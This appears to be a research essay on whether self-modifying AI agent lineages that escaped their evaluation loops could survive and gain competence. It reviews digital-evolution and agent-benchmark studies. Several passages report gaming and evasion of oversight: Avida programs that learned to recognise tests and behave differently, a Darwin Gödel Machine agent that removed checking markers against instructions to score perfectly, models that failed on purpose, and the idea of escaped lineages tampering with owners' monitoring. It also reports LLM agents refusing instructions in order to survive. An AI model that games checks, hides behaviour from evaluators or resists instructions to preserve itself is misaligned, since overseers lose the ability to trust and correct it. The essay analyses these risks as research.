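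The world would then select among the tests, because a lineage whose test favoured agents that persisted would leave more copies than one whose test favoured something else. *The convergent dynamic we missed* makes a general argument of this kind. It distinguishes internal optimisation, in which a system's parts come to serve its explicit goals, from external selection, which favours parts that meet the needs of continued existence, whether or not anybody has stated those needs. On this account, a lineage can add its own selection to the world's selection but cannot replace it.

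This is right, but external selection among tests would follow the same arithmetic as selection among variants. Suppose two lineages start with equal numbers, and one has a better test that lets it grow 5% faster each month. It would take about 45 months to make up 90% of the population. If both lineages revised their tests daily, each would have made nearly 1,400 revisions by then. External selection would quickly eliminate a test that halved a lineage's growth, but a slightly bad test could last for years, and the lineage could drift far from what survival required.

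A lineage might avoid this by testing for survival on purpose. Boudry and Friederich mention, but leave outside the scope of their paper, an argument that an advanced AI would value self-preservation even without natural selection, because continuing to exist helps with almost any goal. An agent that reasoned this way could include persistence in its test from the start, without the thousands of generations that Boudry allows for a survival drive to develop. It would need goals that extend beyond its current task and an accurate idea of what would keep its copies running. Today's research loops don't test for either.

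A rogue lineage would also need to keep its test reliable. The discussion of *Deconfusing AI and evolution* (2025) raises a version of this problem about controlling an autonomous AI. If a controller corrects the AI's errors, something must correct the controller's errors, and so on without end. One answer there is redundancy, in which many copies of a component check each other so that it never changes. A rogue lineage could protect its test in the same way, but a fixed test would become outdated as the lineage's surroundings changed. If agents could edit the test, they could also make it easier. A variant that approved all its children would initially have twice as many as one that approved half of them, and it would spread unless the extra children were much worse at surviving.

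Using survival records as the test would solve part of this problem, because the records come from the world and not from the lineage's idea of it. But they describe only dangers that the lineage has already met. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 agents could withstand a clean-up. Before the first clean-up, the records would show no advantage for those 10. Slow, undirected selection would leave them alone, but a lineage that promptly switched all its agents to the design with the best record would probably delete them, leaving all 10,000 agents with the same weakness when the clean-up came.

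## Whether selection by survival alone produces competence

A rogue lineage that tested its own members could choose which abilities to keep. If it ran no tests, its abilities would depend on which agents kept running and made copies, and those agents might become more capable or merely better at copying. Researchers have run similar experiments since the 1960s, first on molecules, then on short computer programs and recently on a language model. Molecules and short programs cannot plan, so experiments on them are poor evidence of how fast agents would change, but better evidence of what happens to an ability that doesn't help its carrier make more copies.

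### RNA that only had to multiply

The virus Qβ, which infects bacteria, stores its genes in RNA. These include genes for its coat and for part of the enzyme that copies the RNA. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked what would happen to this RNA if the only demand on it was to multiply as fast as possible. They let it copy in the same kind of mixture as in the experiment Lewontin described, moved 8% of the liquid to a fresh tube and started again, for a total of 74 transfers. The molecules that had made the most copies were the most likely to be transferred. To keep favouring the fastest, the researchers gradually cut the copying time from 20 minutes to 5.

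After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced RNA that could make working viruses. By the 74th, the molecules had lost 83% of their length. Each minute, the final variant produced 2.6 times as much RNA by weight as the original, or about 15 times as many copies, because its molecules were only about a sixth as long. According to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final variant had lost all three of the original genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme recognises. This took less than 14 hours of copying because an RNA generation lasts minutes, whereas sorting agents by survival could take years.

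The lost genes were essential to the virus in nature. In the tube, the researchers supplied the enzyme and no molecule needed a coat, so the genes only made copying take longer. Another review, *RNA World Modeling*, describes a different outcome in an experiment where the Qβ enzyme had to be made from a gene carried by the RNA. Molecules with the gene persisted, but so did parasitic RNAs that relied on enzyme made from other molecules, and the two kinds alternated as the most common.

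Selection also gave RNA new abilities. In *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969) reduced one of the four building blocks to 1% of the usual amount. Two series of transfers under this shortage produced a variant that doubled every 1.16 minutes in the poor mixture, compared with 1.81 minutes for a variant they had selected in a rich one. The new variant was no shorter. It also copied faster when any of the other three building blocks was scarce, so its ability to cope with shortage was fairly general.

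Levisohn and Spiegelman thought the number of such variants depended on how ingeniously experimenters designed the conditions. By choosing the mixture, the researchers determined what made a molecule successful. Survival fitness in a designed environment therefore depends partly on the designer's choices.

### Tierra and its parasites

The biologist Thomas Ray ran a similar experiment with computer programs. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory held 60,000 instructions. Ray simulated the computer partly for safety, because programs that evolved on a real one might become viruses that were hard to eradicate.

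Ray wrote the first program by hand. It was 80 instructions long and did nothing except copy itself. The simulator gave each program a share of processor time in turn and flipped random bits so that programs would vary. Once the memory was 80% full, the simulator began to delete programs, mostly the oldest and those that made errors. It never scored or copied programs, so a program spread only if its own code, or a neighbour's, copied it.

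In Tierra, parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions executed, and a single mutation was enough to produce one. Each program marked its parts with short patterns, and the mutation made a pattern in the middle match the one at the end. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only that much, leaving out its copying routine. The shortened offspring could still reproduce by running a neighbour's copying routine, because Tierra let programs run each other's code.

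Some programs of 79 instructions resisted these parasites, but a parasite of 51 instructions later evolved that could overcome the resistance. Then hyper-parasites appeared. When a parasite used a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine did not return control to the parasite, so the parasite's processor time went into copying the hyper-parasite, and the parasites died out. Later programs could reproduce only when they were next to similar ones, and cheats of 27 instructions evolved that exploited this cooperation.

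These results support Müller and colleagues, who cite Tierra in arguing that selfish behaviour evolves by default. The programs also became more skilful in a sense, since each new kind exploited the one before. But they learned only tricks that helped them copy themselves, and in Tierra no other skill would have brought them more copies.

According to Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, the smallest program to appear had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. Programs did not always shrink, however. That depended on how Ray shared out the processor time:

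| Which programs the sharing rule favoured | What evolved |
|---|---|
| Short ones | Many small parasites and the programs they lived off |
| Neither short nor long ones | Lengths in the 80s for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then an abrupt change to lengths of about 400 to 800 |
| Long ones | Steady growth, usually up to several hundred instructions, but to more than 23,000 in one run |

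Longer programs were not necessarily more skilled. Two communities died out after their programs grew about ten times as long, probably because the mutation rate had stayed the same and almost every copy now contained errors. Ray later wrote in *Evolution of Complexity* that Tierra always settled into permanent stasis after a period of rich adaptation. Before that, the community of programs arguably became more complex, but individual programs generally did not.

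### Broken and working sensors

Ray and Hart (1999), in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, moved Tierra onto a network of real computers to see whether a more varied environment would do better. It ran in the background and paused whenever somebody used the machine, so processor time was plentiful on some machines and absent on others. The first program had ten "cells", parts that ran side by side. Two each copied half of the program, and the other eight gathered data about conditions on other machines and worked out where to send the offspring.

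Software bugs then kept the sensors from working properly, and programs lost the genes for sensing and for dividing work between types of cell. The project's page *Non-functional Sensory System* describes one such program, which used only 125 of its 4,352 bytes. *Functional Sensory System* reports that after the researchers fixed the sensors, the sensory system stayed intact indefinitely, even though much else in the programs changed.

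The experimenters still did not score the programs. The only change was that the sensors now gave correct information, and programs that used it reached better machines. In some programs, the sensory cells later split into two groups with different tasks, which raised the number of cell types from two to three. Ray regarded this as the first sign of the kind of complexity the project was meant to produce. The gain is modest for a system built to encourage it, and the first program already had most of the necessary code. Ray also wrote that no digital system had yet evolved anything with more than several thousand bits of genetic information, and that nobody could tell how far evolution in computers would go.

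### Paying for solved tasks in Avida

Avida, a later system in the same tradition, rewards abilities unrelated to copying. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* that when a program solves a task chosen by the experimenters, it gets extra processor time, which speeds up its built-in copying instruction. This lies between the two kinds of fitness, because programs still survive by copying themselves but the experimenters decide which skills make copying faster.

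Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to study how programs cope with high mutation rates without letting them also become faster at copying themselves. The system therefore tested every mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose again, because the programs had evolved to recognise the inputs of the isolated test and stop copying when they received them (Lehman, Clune et al., *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, 2020).

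Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Programs evolved that performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test and copied quickly afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any program that outpaced its ancestors.

Boudry and Friederich pointed out that deception requires motives to hide. Avida's programs had none, yet they behaved differently when Ofria tested them. It was enough that the test killed programs that showed what they could do, and that the programs could tell the test from the rest of their world. So Boudry and Friederich's point holds for deliberate deception, but selection can produce the same outward behaviour without it.

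### Copying and problem-solving from random code

Ray and the builders of Avida started with programs that could already copy themselves. Cicala and colleagues instead used 524,288 random 32-byte strings, which they ran as code on a simulated Z80, a simple 1970s processor. They divided the strings into 32 groups and gave each group a formula to calculate. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so the harder formulas required loops.

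In each round, a small share of programs mutated and every program was tested on three inputs. A program that failed had a 30% chance of starting an encounter. Passing raised this to as much as 100%, minus a penalty for slow calculation. With the usual penalty, a program that could solve its task started 2.3 to 3.3 times as many encounters as one that could not.

In each encounter, the system joined two programs end to end and ran the result. The first program reproduced if its code copied itself over the second. The system did not copy programs itself, so a program that solved its task but could not copy itself gained nothing from its extra encounters.

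Copying and problem-solving emerged together, but at first they competed for space. The first programs to spread needed all 32 bytes to copy themselves, and the number of solved tasks fell as these programs took over. Later, programs evolved that copied themselves with a single block-copy instruction and a few bytes of preparation. This left room for other code, so the number of solved tasks rose. The early phase resembles what happened to Spiegelman's RNA, even though these programs could have more than doubled their encounters by solving a task. That reward did not help while they had no room for task-solving code.

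The compact programs took over even in runs without tests, because mutations broke them less often. The tests only sped this up. Cicala and colleagues then removed the block-copy instruction and its close relatives. Programs now evolved a more complex mechanism, a loop that copied one byte at a time. The tests rewarded calculation, but here they also led to better copying, since the loop consistently took over only in runs with tests. Without them, the takeover was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

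Rewarding the final ability was not enough either. In one comparison, Cicala and colleagues gave the whole population a single task, so that 32 times as many programs as usual worked on it, and repeated this for every task. The programs solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. Programs solved the harder tasks when 5% of encounters were with a partner from anywhere in the population, which let code that had evolved for an easy task spread to a group with a harder one. An environment that rewarded only a finished skill might therefore never produce it.

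Cicala and colleagues also ran a version in which the system copied the programs, as in most benchmark-scored loops. These programs solved more of the hard tasks, because they could use all 32 bytes for calculating and their offspring were exact copies apart from mutations. Having to evolve their own way of reproducing led populations to solutions by more varied routes, but it was a handicap for solving problems.

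Once again, some programs could distinguish the test from an encounter, although nobody had selected for that. The system put the input to the formula in one of the processor's storage cells, which held zero during every encounter but almost never during the test. Under the penalty for slow calculation, a minority of runs produced programs that checked this cell and stopped early if it was not zero. This was harmless, since the programs saved steps and still gave correct answers.

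### Taking the score away

The experiments so far either had no score or kept one throughout. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, 2026) phased one out. It simulated 512 simple agents on a grid of reacting chemicals, where they could move, release a chemical or do nothing. At first, a score based on how much energy the agents gathered influenced which of them reproduced. Sharma reduced the score's weight to zero over 2,000 generations, which left only physical limits, such as a ban on offspring whose genome needed too much energy to run.

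Without a benchmark score, the population kept evolving for the full 10,000 generations in 7 of 12 runs, meaning that some new mutations still lasted. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere between 30% and 83%. The other runs failed because genomes needed too many resources, a single lineage crowded out the rest, or the population drifted without direction. In all seven successful runs, the measured variety of the agents' behaviour levelled off at about the same value.

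Even this result required two mechanisms that Sharma had built. One adjusted the physical limits to keep 70–90% of the population viable. The other kept an archive of varied earlier genomes, cut back overly dominant lineages, and reintroduced old genomes when novelty fell too low. Without either one, more than 90% of runs failed. Neither mechanism scored agents on a task, but both sustained the population in a way that nothing in an open environment would. The failure rate without them is probably the most relevant figure for a rogue lineage.

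Sharma then tried to get past the plateau. Letting agents signal to each other through the chemicals made no difference over 50,000 generations, compared with a control in which agents spent the same energy but released nothing. A new kind of genome that could grow more complex networks produced growth in a small first test. In that version, however, the program protected new designs by fitness sharing, a standard method that divides fitness among similar individuals. This requires some measure of fitness, so it is doubtful that the version was free of scoring.

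Sharma analysed a single run of a later version, in which the agents' networks grew from about 52 to 467 nodes and behaviour became more varied. A run limited to 52 nodes stagnated, which suggests that the growth mattered. But Sharma could remove 80% of the connections in the large network before performance suffered, and performance collapsed only at 90%. Sharma concludes that the function was spread across the network, but the simpler explanation is that the agents did not need most of those connections.

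### A language model that collected storage space

*Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing survival fitness with a language model. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that anyone can download, could write and run code in a simulated computer network. Its aim was to gain storage space, a stand-in for survival because an agent with more space could store more backups of itself or its data.

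The researchers kept the records of runs that had gained space. Once a version had produced 4,500 training examples, they retrained the model on these and 500 general programming examples, which were added so that it would not lose other skills. The retrained model became the next version, and the cycle repeated. They ran three lineages of 13 versions each, which followed the same procedure up to version 5 and then differed in their training examples.

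The table gives the share of the available space that each version gained, averaged over three separate test runs:

| Lineage | Training data after version 5 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 5 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terese | All earlier rounds | 3.1% | 10.9% | 12.8% | 16.6% |
| Miri | The three latest rounds | 3.4% | 2.8% | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Katalin | The three most successful earlier rounds | 4.3% | 4.6% | 8.9% | 5.7% |

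The best lineage, Terese, rose from about 3% to 17%, and more than half of that gain came from the first retraining. That retraining also raised the share of its code that ran successfully from 26% to 70%. Much of the early improvement therefore probably came from learning to write code that worked in this setting.

Dodgson and colleagues draw conclusions from the differences between the lineages, but most of the gap between Terese and Miri had opened before their training differed. At version 5, after identical treatment, Terese gained twice as much space as Miri. From then on, Terese added 3.8 percentage points, while Miri added 2.8 using far less data. Katalin peaked at 11.6% in version 10 and then lost most of its gain. Dodgson and colleagues think that training on the best rounds from different periods mixed incompatible strategies. They may be right, but with only one lineage of each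 kind, bad luck could also explain the decline.

The new skill was narrow. On HumanEval, a standard test of short programming problems, the original model solved 77.6% at the first attempt and the final versions solved between 74.1% and 75.6%. The models mostly refined, merged or dropped strategies and seldom invented new ones. Some of what they learned carried over to a Windows-based version of the environment, where Terese's final version gained 15.7% of the space, compared with 3.6% for the original model.

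### Whether the storage experiment had an evaluator

The system built by Dodgson and colleagues has an evaluator, although they claim that it uses no reward and no external criterion of fitness, which makes "proxy optimisation impossible". The researchers instruct the model to find and free up space. A program measures the space before and after each run and keeps only the runs with a gain. People decide when to retrain the model, on which data, and when to replace the old version. The number of bytes gained comes from the outside world, which makes it harder to fake than a human's opinion, but it is still a score on a task that somebody chose.

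The experiment also had no deaths. A version that gained no space kept running until it had produced enough data, and nobody reported that an agent used the space to store a copy of itself. Selection acted on the records of what the model did, while the model itself survived because the researchers chose to keep it. When the model damaged a simulated network until it stopped working, the program generated a new one. A lineage that depended on its machines would lose them by behaving this way, so the experiment may have rewarded habits that would make such a lineage less likely to survive.

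One result suggests that the models adapted to how the researchers kept records. From version 6 onwards, none of the code that Terese and Katalin wrote during data collection worked at the first attempt, although most of it eventually ran. Dodgson and colleagues believe that the models had learned to fail on purpose because error messages gave them useful information.

The training procedure offers a simpler explanation. A run without errors produced three training examples, while a run with failed attempts and corrections produced more. Each example got full credit if the run ended up gaining space. Retraining on such data would teach a model to fail first whether or not failing helped it. If so, the failures spread because they left more copies in the training data. This is a small case of the proxy problem that the system was supposed to rule out.

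### What the surroundings reward

In all these experiments, an ability lasted if it produced a net gain in copies, whether or not anyone scored it. The clearest case is network Tierra, where the same sensors disappeared while they were faulty and persisted once they worked. Language models in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market fit the same pattern, with accuracy collapsing when wrong answers carried no penalty. Survival alone can therefore produce competence, but only in abilities that help programs survive in their environment, and only if programs have the resources to maintain those abilities and the steps toward them also aid survival.

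In an open environment, selection would favor whatever kept an agent's copies running. That could include considerable skill with computers, since agents would have to deal with unfamiliar machines and with owners trying to remove them. It would not include proving theorems or giving sound medical advice unless somebody gave the agents money or computing power in return. Dodgson and colleagues mention money as an alternative to storage space. An agent that depended on payments from customers would need much broader abilities, but the customers would then be doing part of an evaluator's work.

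Agents would probably lose unrewarded abilities more slowly than Spiegelman's RNA did. The RNA could drop one stretch after another, but a frozen model carries all its skills together, so an agent cannot delete its knowledge of chemistry to save space. It could lose tools and notes from its scaffold one at a time, but the model's skills would disappear only if copies switched to a different model. A smaller model that ran on more machines would have much the same advantage as a shorter strand of RNA.

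## Whether benchmark gains carry over outside the benchmark

An agent that escaped from a benchmark-scored loop would start with abilities selected for benchmark scores rather than survival. How much those abilities helped it survive would depend on how well they worked outside the benchmark. Researchers have mostly tested this by running evolved agents on other benchmarks.

### From one benchmark to another

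Zhang and colleagues took the best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine had evolved on SWE-bench and tested it on Polyglot, which had not been used to evolve it. It solved 28.9% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The best agent evolved on Polyglot solved 30.7%, so the agent evolved on SWE-bench achieved almost nine tenths of that gain.

Transfer in the reverse direction, from Polyglot to SWE-bench, was much weaker. The best Polyglot agent solved 24.5% of the SWE-bench tasks and the starting agent solved 20.0%, a difference of nine tasks out of 200. With the run-to-run noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, one of two equally good agents would lead the other by at least that much in roughly one comparison out of 11. Transfer was probably weaker in this direction because SWE-bench tasks require an agent to find and change code across a large project. Tools built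 for that also help with Polyglot's mostly single-file exercises, but tools built for those exercises help little with large projects.

The evolved scaffold also worked with other models. On SWE-bench, o3-mini solved 23.0% of the tasks with the starting scaffold and 33.0% with the evolved one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 19.0% to 59.5%, a bigger gain than the loop had achieved with the older model it ran on. But with the starting scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than that older model, probably because having to overwrite whole files held both back. Some of the transferred gain therefore came from removing a limitation of the researchers' simple starting scaffold. An agent that started from a good commercial scaffold would have less to gain this way.

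Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, started from such a scaffold, that of Salesforce's agent Monet. They evolved it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and its score with GPT-5.5 rose from 75.5% to 83.2%. They then ran the evolved scaffold unchanged on 500 SWE-bench tasks, using Claude Opus 4.8, and it solved 84.2%, compared with 80.8% for a different scaffold with special code-repair skills. They did not report Monet's SWE-bench score before evolution, so the 3.4-point lead doesn't show how much evolution added. They describe the transferred gain as far smaller than the gains on the benchmarks they evolved on.

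The same project produced a much larger transfer in web browsing. The loop evolved Monet on 300 invented requests, which a model scored, and the share of 1,260 real tasks that it solved legitimately rose from 43.5% to 93.0%. However, Monet was built for coding, and most of the rise only brought it level with an existing browser scaffold, which solved 86.1% with the same model.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, changed how agents edit themselves. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an agent learns from one failed task at a time. Their agents can also compare their own attempts at several tasks, or study how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. With the open model Qwen3.6-35B, this raised the score on a 60-task version of Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.2%. They then froze their scaffold, along with one that the Huxley-Gödel Machine had evolved from the same starting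 agent, and tested both on two harder benchmarks related to SWE-bench.

| System | Evolved on | Gain there, in points | Unseen test | Gain there, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 30.0 | Polyglot | 14.7 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 16.5 | SWE-bench | 4.5 |
| DarwinX | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 7.7 | SWE-bench | 3.4, over a different scaffold |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 42.4 | SWE-bench Pro | 10.0 |
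| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 42.4 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 13.3 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 27.1 | SWE-bench Pro | −3.4 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 27.1 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 1.6 |

The gain shrank in every row, though points on benchmarks of different difficulty are only roughly comparable. The last four rows also probably come from tests of about 60 tasks, where 3.4 points is two tasks. Gains from evolved scaffolds seem to carry over better to new models than to new kinds of task. When Liu and colleagues replaced Qwen with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the scaffold they had evolved on SWE-bench scored 75.0%, compared with 45.0% for the starting scaffold. That would matter for a rogue lineage, which might have to use whatever model fitted the machines it could get.

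### When experience makes an agent worse

All the tests so far involved coding or other computer work, and most compared a single evolved agent with a single starting agent. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *EvoAgentBench*, applying three automatic methods that help agents learn from past tasks to web research, algorithms, software repair and office work. One method retrieves the most similar past case, another retrieves general strategies distilled from past attempts, and the third evolves a single prompt for everything. Each method was tested with two scaffolds and three models in all four areas, which made 24 comparisons per method.

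Gao and colleagues chose the 267 test tasks so that each shared at least one useful procedure with the 528 training tasks, which should favour transfer. Even so, the agent did worse in 17 of the 72 comparisons, including at least one for every method. The worst result came from retrieving similar past cases, which cut the success rate in software repair from 45.8% to 9.5%. The average change for each combination of method and model ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 5.7.

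They also prepared a set of skills from the training tasks, with experts reviewing the doubtful cases, and matched these skills to the test tasks using labels that the automatic methods could not see. These skills helped in all 24 comparisons, so the training tasks did contain useful lessons. The difficulty lay in extracting the right ones and recognising when to use them. A rogue lineage that kept notes would face the same difficulty with nobody to label its situations, and it would also have to notice when a note was doing harm.

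Hyperagents reports more success in transferring a more general ability. Zhang and colleagues took agents that had evolved on paper review and robot reward design and had them build new agents for grading solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems. The transferred agents produced better graders than the initial agent did. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part that rewrites agents, not the part that solves tasks. This is probably the most useful kind of gain for an escaped lineage, since habits such as recording each version's performance do not depend on the subject. But those records were informative because an evaluator scored the graders in the new domain too. Zhang and colleagues add that their experiments used fixed tasks and frozen models, and do not establish that improvement accelerates or continues without limit.

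### How much of a gain is skill

A scaffold can also score higher because it uses more computing power or exploits a quirk of the benchmark. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) separated these effects with two tests. In one, they gave the starting scaffold as much computing power as the evolved one used, for instance by letting it answer ten times and take the majority answer. In the other, they disabled shortcuts in the evolved scaffold that an AI agent had found and a person had checked. Because the search could miss shortcuts, the remaining gain was an upper limit on the real improvement.

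A study of 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution method found a gain beyond noise in 21. On average, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, which leaves about a third for anything more general.

The most extreme case came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The scaffold evolved for a tiny model grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and solved every task it had evolved on, but it never called the model. It used a table to look up where objects usually are and followed fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them. Like Spiegelman's RNA, it had lost a general ability that its environment did not require. This would be good adaptation in a world that never changed, and the agent would need very little compute, but the table would be useless in a different house.

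Results for software repair were much better. In four of the five combinations with a real gain on SWE-bench, at least 94% of the gain remained after both corrections. But in two of those four, the evolved scaffold did worse than the starting one on tasks kept out of the loop. Apparently, an improvement can depend on the particular tasks used in the loop even if an inspector would find no shortcut in it.

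Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared evolution with simply trying again. They gave each method five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and averaged the results over three models:

| Method | No tests available | Tests available to pick the answer or scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Starting scaffold, best of five attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
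| Evolved scaffold, one attempt | 67.4% | 69.7% |

In the first column, the model itself had to judge which attempt was best or what to change in the scaffold. Evolution did no better there than leaving the scaffold unchanged, and with GPT-5.4 the score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. These conditions are closer to those outside the laboratory, where nobody gives the agent correct answers.

Evolution did help in the long puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, whose rules the player has to discover. It beat repeated attempts with a fixed scaffold by 80%. Wang and colleagues suggest that such games suit evolution because they are unfamiliar, leave much room for improvement and give detailed feedback along the way. An agent on an unfamiliar computer gets some feedback of this kind because it sees at once whether a command worked, but it doesn't see whether the command made it more likely to be running next month.

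### What the transfer tests leave out

None of these experiments measured whether an agent could keep itself running, earn anything, or manage without a budget supplied by someone else. In each case, the researchers started the agent, paid for the model, and decided when to stop it. Moving from SWE-bench to Polyglot changes the programming tasks but none of these conditions.

Some recent tests come closer to measuring survival fitness. According to *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), most existing benchmarks score completed tasks and at best report resource use afterwards. Its 304 tasks give the agent a budget and price its actions, so the best choice can depend on what it can afford. In the freelance simulation of *EcoGym* (2026), an agent earns money and pays daily costs, and the run ends if its money or energy reaches zero. This resembles survival fitness in that an agent can go bankrupt, but the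 designers still chose the jobs and the scoring formula.

The evolved scaffolds in the transfer experiments did not face tests like these, and there is little other evidence. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that would cover their own costs, finds limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long periods in realistic conditions. One obstacle is that agents build on their own earlier output, so mistakes accumulate over many steps. A high score on short repair tasks is weak evidence that an agent can avoid this problem, because each task starts afresh.

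### The price of extra attempts

Some changes that raise benchmark scores could even hurt an agent that had to cover its own expenses. Benchmarks seldom count the cost of computation, so a self-modification loop doesn't select against expensive methods. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents, for example, make several attempts at a task and have a model choose among them.

Suppose that an agent solves 50% of its tasks and each attempt costs $c$. A new version makes three attempts and picks one, so it solves 60% at a cost of $3c$. If each solved task earns $R$, the new version is more profitable only when

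$$0.6R - 3c > 0.5R - c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad R > 20c$$

The extra attempts solve 0.1 more tasks on average and cost $2c$, so they are profitable only if each solved task earns more than 20 times the cost of one attempt. One attempt at a SWE-bench task in the Darwin Gödel Machine's evaluations cost about $6, so the agent would have to earn more than about $117 per solved task.

| Earnings per solved task | Average profit per task, old version | Average profit per task, new version |
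|---|---|---|
| $4c$ | $1.0c$ | $-0.6c$ |
| $10c$ | $4.0c$ | $3.0c$ |
| $20c$ | $9.0c$ | $9.0c$ |
| $40c$ | $19.0c$ | $21.0c$ |

A benchmark that counts solved tasks would score the new version higher in every row. At $4c$, a lineage that adopted the new version would go from making a profit to running out of money.

The threshold of 20 applies when tasks are scarce and computing power is easy to buy. If there are always more tasks but the agent has a limited number of processors, the old version does better at any price. With the computing power that the new version uses on one task, the old version can attempt three different tasks and solve 1.5 of them on average, compared with 0.6 for the new version.

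The example assumes that the agent triples its effort on every task, which a better scaffold would not do. In DarwinX, the evolved scaffold used about as many steps as before on the 69 tasks that both versions could solve. Its extra effort went to the six tasks that it newly solved, where the typical attempt grew from 89,000 tokens to 380,000. If all six went from failure to success, each extra success took about 291,000 more tokens, or 3.3 times as many as the old attempt used. A solved task would then need to earn only a little more than 3.3 times the cost of an old attempt, instead of 20 times. The true threshold is somewhat higher, because this estimate leaves out any tasks on which the scaffold used more tokens and still failed.

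An agent also gains more from retrying if it can recognise a correct answer. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, five attempts raised the score by about 14 points when the benchmark's tests picked the answer, but by only about four when the model did. Some customers would in effect provide a test, for instance by rejecting a program that crashes. On jobs without such feedback, the agent would pay for five attempts and get the smaller gain.

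Learning from experience does not reliably make agents more efficient. Gao and colleagues found that the evolved prompt increased the number of steps agents took in four of six settings, by as much as 45%, while their expert-reviewed skills reduced it in four of six. Selection by survival would work against the added steps only if computing power was scarce enough for the difference to affect which copies kept running.

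### Gains that exist only for the scorer

In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Late in long tasks, the model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as ordinary text, without running anything. In one case, its output stated that all the tests had passed when it had run none.

The researchers had the scaffold add special markers to its record whenever the agent actually used a tool, so that markers in the model's own text would show it was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, and the loop ran for 150 iterations.

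One agent reached the perfect score after only two changes in its lineage by removing the markers, although its instructions told it not to change them. The model could still invent results, but it had no markers to copy, so the checking program found none and recorded no fault. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting claims about tools it had not used. A loop that kept only the highest scorer would have selected the agent that cheated.

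This cheating occurred even though the researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and they found it was more common when they did not hide the program. It is a more direct case of the danger Harris described, in which whatever satisfies the evaluator gets reproduced, and it did not require any intention to deceive.

That agent's advantage would disappear outside the loop. An agent that wrongly believed it had saved a file or started a copy would do worse than one that had really stopped inventing results. Selection by survival would be stricter than the benchmark here, because an invented result doesn't keep an agent running.

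But a habit of interfering with checks might be useful outside the benchmark, where computer owners also run monitoring programs. The agent in this experiment altered only its own record, so it showed no ability to defeat someone else's monitoring. Still, self-modification loops might repeatedly reward tampering, and agents might keep that tendency when they run elsewhere.

Evolution does not always make agents cheat more. When Zhang and colleagues audited Monet's work in the browser, they found 293 runs with forbidden shortcuts, such as reading data meant only for the scorer, before evolution and 17 afterwards. The evolved scaffold taught the agent to use a website's ordinary functions and to check that its changes had been saved. They caution that other safeguards may have contributed. Still, an agent with a workable honest method has less to gain from cheating, and that advantage would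 carry over to a new environment.

### What comes with the frozen model

Much of an escaped agent's ability would come from its underlying model rather than from the self-editing loop. Qwen3.6-35B, with an unevolved scaffold, solved 68.3% of a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The agent that the Huxley-Gödel Machine had evolved on the same tasks, using earlier models, solved 56.7%. A lineage could therefore gain more by switching to a newer model than from a long run of self-editing.

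The model also limits what self-editing can achieve. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) evolved separate scaffolds for several text-based games without changing the model. Progress rose from 42.0% to 81.3% in a simple navigation game and from 11.6% to 44.6% in a survival game, but only from 0.0% to 0.2% in NLE, a very hard dungeon game. The model almost never made progress in NLE, so the loop had no successes to learn from. Some scaffolds worked on unseen levels of the same kind of game, but Zhou does not expect them to transfer automatically to very different games. An environment that quickly destroyed most copies might resemble NLE, with many failures and little information about what would have worked.

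Models may also come with behaviour that looks like a wish to survive. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed eight models in a simulated world where agents used up energy, died when it ran out, and could share it, reproduce or kill each other for it. The instructions did not tell them to survive. In one test, the researchers told an agent to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the path was safe, but compliance fell to 33% when the path crossed poison that would soon kill them.

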